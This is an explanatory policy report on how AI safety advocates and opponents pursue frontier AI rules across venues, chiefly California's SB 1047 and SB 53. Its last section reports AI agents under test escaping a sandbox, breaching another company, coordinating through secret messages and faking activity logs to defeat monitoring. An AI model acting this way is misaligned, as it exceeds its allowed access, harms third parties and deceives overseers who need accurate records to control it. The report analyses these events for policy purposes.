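# Where AI safety advocates and their opponents seek rules for frontier AI: legislatures, courts, standards bodies, procurement and international forums

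## What venue shopping is and who is choosing venues for AI rules

Venue shopping means choosing the institution most likely to produce the policy one wants. A group that expects to lose in a legislature can sue, go to a regulator, or take its proposal to another state. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made the practice central to their theory of policy change in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), and much of the later research builds on that book.

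No institution has secured control of the rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so people on both sides still have a reason to shop for a better venue than the one they are in. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, but Congress has not. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compares the state laws.

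### Why the description of an issue matters

*The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework* (Ley and Weber, 2015) uses Baumgartner and Jones's definition of venues as "the institutional locations where authoritative decisions are made concerning a given issue". The theory ties each venue to a policy image, the way people understand and discuss an issue. Most issues allow several images. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) points out that governments restrict tobacco when they see smoking as a health problem and support the industry when they see it as a source of jobs. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for Baumgartner and Jones's book, argued that different venues can be receptive to different definitions of one issue at the same time. A group that loses before an agriculture committee, which treats tobacco as a crop, can try a health committee.

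Nuclear power shows how this works. After the Second World War, a small circle of federal officials, companies and friendly congressional committees ran nuclear policy, and nuclear power had an image as cheap, modern energy. Cairney says this arrangement lasted more than 20 years. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised safety at public licensing hearings. Press coverage turned negative and more congressional committees took an interest. Courts then applied a 1969 environmental law to licences that regulators had already granted, and state and local governments used planning law to delay plants. Each new venue brought in people who saw the issue differently, which gave the next venue a reason to act.

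The same dispute over how to describe the problem is under way for AI. President Trump has spoken of a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Only a national institution can fix a patchwork, but a state legislature or a court can act if the problem is described as an unsafe product.

Venues also affect one another, so a win in one state can have effects far beyond that state's market. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones trace the national tobacco settlement largely to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied.

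These histories are weaker evidence on how often the strategy works. Baumgartner and Jones studied eight issues, and in the best-known ones a powerful industry lost. They later found the same pattern of long stability and sudden change in decades of US budget data, but budget data cannot show that a shift in venue caused the sudden changes.

### How groups choose

Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, accepted the theory's outline but used the case of Canadian forest campaigners who took their cause abroad to show that groups are less calculating than the theory can suggest. She found that they often choose venues experimentally. They also pick venues that suit their organizational needs and identity, so a group of litigators may litigate even where lobbying would work better. Groups sometimes move to a new venue because they have learned to see the problem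 differently.

How readily groups change course is a point of dispute. Ley and Weber read Pralle as saying that settled preferences make groups miss openings elsewhere, and they set against this two campaigns to stop farmers burning grass fields in the Pacific Northwest. In their Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework, a new group weighs three things:

- its own political, legal and technical resources, since lawyers help most in court and scientific evidence helps most before an agency;
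- its opponents' resources for the same venue;
- how open the venue is, which depends on how far opponents control it and how well it receives the group's description of the problem.

In Idaho, farming interests dominated the legislature, so a clean-air group with about 400 members challenged field burning in federal court in 2002, arguing that crop residue was hazardous waste. The judge dismissed the case because the residue was not legally solid waste. But through the suit the group had created a public record of health harm and met specialist lawyers, who found that Idaho's federal air-quality plan did not list field burning as a permitted source of pollution. The legislature amended the plan, and the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the change. A federal appeals court then ruled the approval "arbitrary and capricious", and in 2008 the state moved control of burning from its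 agriculture department to its environmental one. In Washington State, campaigners spent five years in a negotiating forum with growers without success, then won a phase-out from a local air board and a statewide ban from an environmental agency.

Ley and Weber interviewed 35 people and call their findings suggestive. Both campaigns won, so the cases offer little evidence about groups that adapt and still lose. Ley (2016), in *Vested Interests, Venue Shopping, and Policy Stability*, tested the framework on a similar fight in Oregon, where a farming group controlled the legislature and kept the issue out of other venues for years. He found that weaker groups can still gain by threatening to take an issue to another venue. This matters for AI because a bill or lawsuit may be effective as a threat.

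The broadest evidence comes from Gause and Lorenz (2024), *Lobbying venue selection under separation of powers and resource constraints*. The paper divides US federal lobbying disclosures from 2008 to 2016 into about 1.1 million observations, each covering one registrant's work for one client on one issue in one quarter. Registrants lobbied Congress in 76% of these, the executive branch in 40% and both in 16%. The paper measures resources by the number of lobbyists on the issue. An increase of two standard deviations in that number, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with a rise of more than 30 percentage points in the probability of lobbying both branches. Groups were also more likely to lobby the branch whose leaders shared their views, but only by about 5 points.

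When the public cared more about an issue, the groups with the fewest lobbyists shifted from Congress towards agencies, while the best-resourced groups concentrated on Congress. This contradicted the researchers' prediction.

The main finding, that more money lets groups lobby in more venues, looks solid. The claim that lobbying one branch substitutes for lobbying the other is less certain. Gause and Lorenz dropped filings that named no venue, so every remaining registrant that skipped Congress had lobbied the executive branch, and some of the apparent trade-off comes from that selection. The disclosures also leave out courts and state governments, where much of the dispute over AI has taken place. *Shopping in the political arena*, a survey of charter-school advocates in three states, fills part of that gap. Most advocates went to whichever venue was already working on their issue, and those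 with limited resources again used fewer venues.

### Who is choosing

The safety groups often work together, though their aims only partly overlap. Encode, which began as the youth group Encode Justice, sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. (In California a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it.) In *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Economic Security California Action gave wider access to computing power as much prominence as safety. In September 2026 Encode signed a letter to the US Senate with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and the consumer group Public Citizen. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. These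 groups are trying to work in several venues with few people. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) cites an estimate that only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California.

AI companies have far more money and do not act as a bloc. An official analysis for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among SB 53's supporters and industry groups among its opponents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied. Companies have also changed sides between venues, so a company's stance in one is a poor guide to its stance in another. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, and a year later signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

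Investors and industry-funded groups have put most of their effort into stopping or overriding state laws. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helps fund Leading the Future, a political committee that spends on elections. Free-market organizations want much the same result for their own reasons. In January 2026, a coalition of them asked Congress to temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, arguing that fragmented rules threaten national security (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, 2026).

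Governments run the venues and also shop among them. The White House has backed bills in Congress, ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws, and pressed Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (MultiState, 2026). State officials have lobbied Congress in the other direction. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) announced the objections of 36 of its members in *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. Many state laws are at stake. The Next Web (2026) counted 1,208 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 145 enacted, though most concern matters such as deepfakes and chatbots rather than frontier models.

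### What each venue can do

Some venues can bind a developer, some can pay it, and some can only advise. Several can block what another venue has done.

| Venue | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| State legislatures and Congress | Bind every developer a law covers; fund agencies | Veto, later repeal, and for states federal override |
| Governors and the president | Block a bill by veto; direct agencies by executive order | A successor can withdraw an order |
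| Courts | Block a law; order a defendant to stop or to pay | Judges rule only on the cases that parties bring |
| NIST, the US standards agency, and its AI testing center, CAISI | Advise; test models that developers submit | No power of their own to compel a developer |
| Government purchasing offices | Pay, and attach conditions to the money | Reach only companies that want the contract |
| European Union | Bind companies that sell in its 27 member states | Lawmakers can delay or amend the rules |
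| AI summits and the United Nations | Advise, record promises, negotiate treaties | A treaty binds only the states that join it |

These powers combine when a statute or contract makes a voluntary standard binding, or when a lawsuit pushes a legislature to act, as one did in Idaho. Courts may also be more open to outsiders than people assume. Ley found in *The Costs and Benefits of American Policy-Making Venues*, using interviews and three case studies, that courts can include more people than other venues do.

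### Preemption, compute thresholds and safety frameworks

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, which it can do to different degrees. A federal floor sets a minimum that states can add to, and the safety groups requested one in their Senate letter. A ceiling sets one national rule that states may not exceed. Congress can also override state law without setting a national rule. The original text of a 2025 budget bill, which Hung (2026) quotes, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", with a few exceptions. Congress dropped that provision. States can also override local rules, as SB 53 does for frontier models.

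A compute threshold decides which models a law covers. It is a total number of arithmetic operations used in training, not a speed per second. US state laws mostly use 10^26 operations and the EU uses 10^25, a tenth as many. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens comes to about 10^26. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It is still a stand-in for what they care about, which is what the model can do.

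A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. It does not set a safety standard that models must meet before release, and Moses notes that no other California law does either. The state frontier laws also require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and each law's definition of that term determines what they must report. According to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to events that cause harm, so near misses in those categories do not count. A law may separately require a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a developer's claims.

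### Two tests for a rule

Comparing rules from such different institutions requires common measures. One is durability, which is whether a rule survives veto, amendment, repeal, preemption, injunction (a court order that stops enforcement) and a change of government. The evidence for it is who attacked the rule, by what route, and how much of the text was left afterwards. A rule that nobody has yet challenged has not been shown to be durable, and a rule that survives in name is barely durable if amendments have removed the duties that mattered.

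A rule is technically sound if its definitions and thresholds can be measured, catch what they are meant to catch, and stay current as models change. To judge this, a reader can compare the text with real models and incidents and see which ones the rule doesn't cover. The Idaho campaigners lost their first case because of such a gap. The smoke that made people ill came from something the statute did not count as waste. Keeping a rule current usually requires someone with authority to revise its terms. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" without a new vote, according to an earlier analysis for the California State Assembly.

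A rule can pass one test and fail the other. For example, an incident-reporting duty that catches almost nothing may last for years because no company has much reason to fight it.

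## California's legislature from SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. Both houses passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a much narrower bill also by Wiener.

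### Why advocates went to Sacramento

California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), so a state law could reach most of the developers that worried safety groups, even without federal action.

Democrats hold California's governorship and large majorities in both houses of its legislature. SB 1047's four authors were all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

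Advocates still needed a legislator willing to carry the bill, and Wiener had a record of acting where federal rules were missing. He had written a state net neutrality law after federal regulators repealed their own rules. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office calls that law the nation's strongest.

Congress had passed nothing on frontier models. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of SB 1047's three outside sponsors, complained in *Setting the Record Straight* that members of Congress "mired in gridlock" were obstructing a state that was ready to act. He was addressing California Democrats. Their party's control of the legislature had made the floor votes easy, but it also meant that the opposition that mattered came from other Democrats.

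### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

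The agency could not have changed the dollar figures, which would only have risen with inflation. This weakened the test, because $100 million for 10^26 operations is $1 per 10^18 operations. Once computing became cheaper than that, a model could have exceeded the compute threshold without being covered by the bill.

The bill aimed to prevent four kinds of "critical harm". The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The third was harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight, through conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The fourth was any other harm of similar gravity.

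Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to ordinary use.

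From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, even if no one had been hurt. The theft of model weights (the trained parameters) would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

Besides developers, SB 1047 covered operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to verify the customer's identity, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut the work down. Cluster operators and auditors who broke the rules faced fines that started at up to $50,000 and could reach $10 million for related violations.

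Developers faced larger penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and a court order.

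SB 1047 would have held developers to a duty of "reasonable care". In deciding whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers. A company could therefore have followed its own protocol and still lost because the protocol was poor.

### The fight over the bill and the veto

Encode Justice co-sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action. Elon Musk backed the bill in a statement that iSideWith reposted. Opponents included OpenAI, Meta and prominent AI researchers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024). In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition of technology and free-market groups argued that the bill's basic error was to regulate the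 development of models instead of their misuse. The software trade association SIIA (2024), writing with the Consumer Technology Association, asked for federal rules and warned that developers would look elsewhere to do business.

Eight California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. House Science Committee Democrats date their letter to Newsom to 15 August 2024, two weeks before the final votes. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) notes that former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill.

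The eight members of Congress argued that developers cannot fully control what users do with their products and stressed the likely effect on open-source software, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The final text partly met this objection by limiting the shutdown and incident-reporting duties to models the developer controlled. But the duty of reasonable care extended to copies that other people had modified or combined with other software, so a company that published its model's weights would have carried some legal risk for what others did with them.

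In a letter to Wiener quoted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, Lofgren also objected that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that the bill would make companies comply with guidelines that nobody had yet written. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that innovation and public safety were complementary. The final text required developers only to "consider" federal guidance. Even so, a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk" is hard to apply without agreed ways to measure that risk, and few existed in 2024.

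The members of Congress were also asking a state to defer to their own institution. After the veto, Lofgren repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level, where Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)). More than two years later, Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law.

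Newsom vetoed the bill for different reasons. He objected that it singled out models by cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

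Supporters of SB 1047 thought Newsom's reasoning was backwards. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if developers build powerful systems unsafely, restrictions on how people use them are unenforceable. Newsom's later conduct also makes his first reason hard to take at face value. SB 53, which he signed, uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test, so it focuses even more on the biggest companies, but it requires less of them than SB 1047 did.

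The legislature had no realistic chance of overriding the governor's veto. The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. An override needs two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly.

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*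 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June.

The report endorsed no bill. It answered Newsom's demand for evidence, but perhaps with a broader idea of evidence than he had meant. Bommasani and colleagues argued that sound policy should draw on modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, as well as on past harms. On that view, the lack of an AI catastrophe so far is no reason to delay regulation. They also wrote that evidence of some severe risks, including AI helping novices develop weapons and loss of control over AI, had grown in the three months since their draft.

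The California Report on Frontier AI Policy described its approach as "trust but verify". It argued that developers know more than anyone else about their models, so the law should make them publish what they know. It cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes cancer, as a warning. But disclosure can only reveal what a developer has found out, and a developer may not look very hard. The report therefore called for outside evaluators, who are independent and have a wider range of expertise, and for legal protection for them and for whistleblowers. It also recommended a system for reporting harmful events, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

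For deciding which developers to cover, the group thought compute thresholds worked best as an easy first filter. It advised against tests based on company size because small firms can build powerful models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. It said lawmakers needed a way to update the number in whatever measure they chose, and to replace the measure altogether.

### SB 53 from July to September 2025

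SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in that form, so the vote is weak evidence of support for regulating frontier models. Wiener added the transparency requirements in the Assembly in July, three weeks after the governor's working group published its report. He linked them to the group's work and to the US Senate's vote days earlier against stopping states from regulating AI.

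The draft of 8 July already gave the attorney general power, from 2027, to update the definition of a covered developer. On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill, with Wiener's agreement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes. Outside auditors would check each year whether developers had followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Fines would rise with the seriousness of a violation, up to $10 million for repeat offences that knowingly endangered life. A developer would have to tell the state when a model first crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. The committee also lowered the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50. But it exempted companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less, a figure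 that Anthropic had recently suggested.

Amendments had removed much of this by 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared for its 11 September hearing, says that they answered "opposition concerns". The amendments removed the audits, the attorney general's power over the definition and the duty to report crossed thresholds. They also raised the revenue test to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies would no longer have to publish assessments of risk from models they use internally, and would instead send only confidential summaries to the state.

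| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 after the July committee | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations; the main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Who can update the coverage test | State agency, with board approval | Attorney general | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
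| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with published reasoning | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| Full shutdown | Developer must have the capability | Developer must disclose whether it has it | No provision |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
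| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats, plus damages | $1 million, or $10 million for repeats | $1 million per violation |

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the enacted duties depend on one definition. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

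- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Falls in share prices do not count as damage. Risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere in similar form are also excluded, which fits the report's advice to ask what AI adds to the dangers of older tools such as search engines.

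The enacted text of SB 53 leaves a large gap on cyberattacks because it covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. SB 1047 covered a model that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure, and the July draft of SB 53 covered one that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. If criminals direct a model step by step through an attack that shuts down a hospital network, the attack falls outside the enacted clause regardless of how many people die. The July draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law requires a single incident, so a long series of smaller thefts would probably not qualify.

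### The enacted duties

Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must write and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, secures unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators. The law lets each company choose its own approach but requires it to follow the framework it publishes. A company that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

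A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report covers basic product information, such as the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. System cards, which many developers already publish, meet the requirement if they contain this information. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

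All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and death or bodily injury results;
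- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last can apply before anyone is harmed. The first is the weakest, because a foreign government could steal a leading model's weights and the developer would not have to report the theft under it until someone was hurt. The July draft counted any theft of weights. Members of the public can also file reports, and from January 2027 the office must publish anonymized totals each year.

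Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This requirement covers a period that release-based rules miss, since a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot check them.

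The whistleblower provisions forbid any frontier developer to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections are strong, but covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily reports of dangers that break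 no law.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the act, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident breaks the law but doesn't risk this fine. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

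### Whether the retreat was worth it

One view is that these concessions allowed SB 53 to become law. Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53. Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compared six state bills with international and industry frameworks and found that elsewhere, too, the most demanding proposals failed and bills that resembled existing industry practice passed. None of the newer bills it studied in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan included a shutdown requirement.

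This argument is persuasive for the large retreat from SB 1047 to the July 2025 version of SB 53, but much less so for the September cuts. The July version never reached Newsom, so nobody knows whether he would have signed it. The cuts also didn't clearly win over the opposition. At the September hearing, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress were still listed as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce still wanted further amendments, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Illinois has since enacted mandatory outside evaluation, so such a requirement could pass, at least in another state under another governor.

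The opposing view, stated in the headline of Winshell's article, is that California traded away "safety and liability provisions". That is accurate, because nothing in SB 53 lets the state stop a release or punish a company for having a poor safety plan. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The September cuts also went against the advice of the experts whose report the law is supposed to implement. They had recommended independent verification and an adaptable threshold, and had warned against tests based on company size. The final law does not require audits, needs new legislation to change its threshold, and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue.

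The law still has force. Before SB 53, no California statute on frontier AI stopped a company from quietly dropping its safety framework when a competitor pulled ahead. Now a large developer has to publish a framework, explain any changes and pay a fine if it breaks its own rules. This sets a minimum for what had been voluntary, which matters most for the companies that were doing the least. But the law gives outsiders no good way to find out whether a company is keeping its word. The state must rely on what developers disclose, on the few employees with protection, and on whatever the attorney general can uncover. Outside audits would have helped with this, and they were the most serious loss among the provisions dropped in September.

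## SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services, describes the online portal the office opened for reports from developers and the public. The law's biggest test came in July, when AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped and broke into another company's systems. According to the state, the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

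### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the legal research organization LawAI, called this the first known autonomous cyber incident caused by AI systems that were not yet public.

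OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could accurately measure how well its models could hack. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no open route to the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

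In late August, the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, written for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) described their findings that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

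### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, three clearly do not fit what happened.

| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, leading to injury or death | No known injuries | No |
| Catastrophic risk that causes harm | An autonomous cyberattack, but far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
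| Loss of control of a model, leading to injury or death | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries | No |
| Deception of the developer, showing increased catastrophic risk | The agents escaped the sandbox and faked logs; the increase in risk is open to argument | Disputed |

The loss-of-control provision describes this kind of event almost exactly, but it applies only if someone is hurt. The remaining provision, on deception, covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or ...". The behavior must occur "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

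Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena pointed out that OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking on a set task in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that breaking out of a sandbox is a form of hacking, but faking logs is harder to explain that way.

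Arnold and Llerena thought the hack was arguably not reportable, but they found the law less clear than the state did. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had just used every available means to solve the task. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to prove. The hack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences of its actions to some degree.

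The August findings make deception much easier to prove, since faking activity logs is a plain attempt to defeat monitoring. The dispute is now about risk, and both sides have a reasonable case. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control or carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Both happened here on a small scale, but the law sets no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. Snow's statement is weak evidence of how the law applies to the facts now known, because he spoke before METR and Redwood published. His office also does not have the final say, since only the attorney general can seek penalties and a court would have to decide.

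More broadly, Arnold and Llerena argue that the law gets the order of events wrong, because a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether risk has increased, without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. Under the statute's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer must give the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, whether it involved internal use of a model, and the reasons the incident qualifies. This adds to the problem, because a developer that is unsure whether an incident qualifies has to argue that it does in order to report it.

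Even a mandatory report would have revealed little about the July hack, because a developer does not have to tell the state how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long the company took to notice, or whether it missed earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena proposed that developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. They also wanted an agency with the power to refine the rules and investigate.

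Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because the bill did not require an injury or deception. But it did require that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

### Compliance and enforcement

The major developers were publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to. But according to KQED's report on the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. SB 53 can hold a company to its current promises, but it lets the company weaken them if it explains the change.

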